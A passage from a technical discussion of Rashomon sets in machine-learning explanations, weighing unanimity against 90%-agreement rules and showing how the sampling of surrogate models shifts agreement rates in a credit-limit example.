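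"Small enough" is again a tolerance, and Laberge and colleagues include this work among the studies that don't settle what a good value of ε is. Reporting the interval at a series of tolerances removes the need to choose one, but not the need to choose which claims to consider. A utility curve can reach zero while the surrogates still have something in common, as in the credit-limit example. A table of breaking tolerances also shows which claims still hold at a given tolerance, which a single curve does not.

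The two replies work best together. The analyst fixes the loss, inputs, model class and list of claims in advance, then publishes every breaking tolerance, including those for claims that failed early. Readers who must act on the results can choose a cut-off based on what is at stake for them, preferably before they look at the table.

### Ninety per cent agreement instead of unanimity

To keep a claim, the analyst could require only, say, 90% of the admitted models to agree, instead of tightening the tolerance. Laberge and colleagues consider a case where 999 models support a statement and one contradicts it. Their rule requires unanimity, so they drop the statement. They admit this may seem too strict, but they give two reasons for keeping the rule.

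First, majority comparisons may not form an ordering. Suppose nine of ten models rank income above spending, and nine of ten rank spending above age. If a different model dissents in each comparison, only eight may rank income above age. A 90% rule then ranks income above spending and spending above age, but does not rank income against age.

With ten or more inputs, the comparisons can even form a cycle. Ten models could each rank ten inputs in the same cyclic order but start from a different input. Nine of the ten would then place each input above the next one in the cycle, including the last above the first. Laberge and colleagues mention methods that repair such inconsistencies, but point out that it then becomes hard to explain why a particular comparison is in the final ordering.

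Their second reason is that one good model that contradicts a claim is enough to cast doubt on it. If the tolerance already separates good models from bad ones, the contradicting model is good, however many models support the claim. They add that if it were worse than the rest, a slightly lower tolerance would remove it. But lowering the tolerance for that purpose would again mean choosing it to get a desired conclusion. It would not help in their five-network example either, where the contradicting model had the second-lowest error.

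The case for requiring a percentage of models to agree, rather than all of them, is strongest in very large model classes, where there may be nothing on which every model agrees. In the unrestricted class that Dai and colleagues studied, none of 1,000 people gets the same answer from every model once the tolerance reaches 0.001. But for data like the German credit records, their formulas imply that at a tolerance of 0.02, at least 90% of the models give the same answer for about two-thirds of people. A report based on unanimity would not distinguish these people from those on whom the models are more evenly split. An analyst who has only a sample of models is already relying on a percentage, since 100 agreeing runs can't rule out that 3% of runs would disagree.

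Any such percentage depends on how the analyst samples the models. The table shows the share of credit-limit surrogates that support each of the three fragile claims at a tolerance of 0.030, under three ways of drawing the weights.

| Claim | Evenly from the whole set | Only surrogates that use the full tolerance | Evenly from surrogates that use at most half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₃ is positive | 88% | 79% | 98% |
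| w₂ is positive | 94% | 85% | over 99% |
| w₁ exceeds w₂ | 95% | 86% | 100% |

With a 90% rule, two of these claims pass under the first method, none under the second and all three under the third, even though the Rashomon set is the same each time. This difference can arise in practice because ordinary training often produces models well inside the tolerance, while sampling uniformly from a large class mostly produces models close to the tolerance limit.

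A percentage is informative when the sampling method itself is of interest. If 95 of 100 training runs produce a surrogate that uses debt, the next run will probably produce one too. But that doesn't show that a surrogate needs debt to imitate the network well. If the best surrogate without debt seems too strange to count as an explanation, the analyst can exclude it from the model class, give the reason and recalculate the breaking tolerance. Readers can then judge the reason, which they can't do when a 90% rule removes the surrogate without a stated reason.
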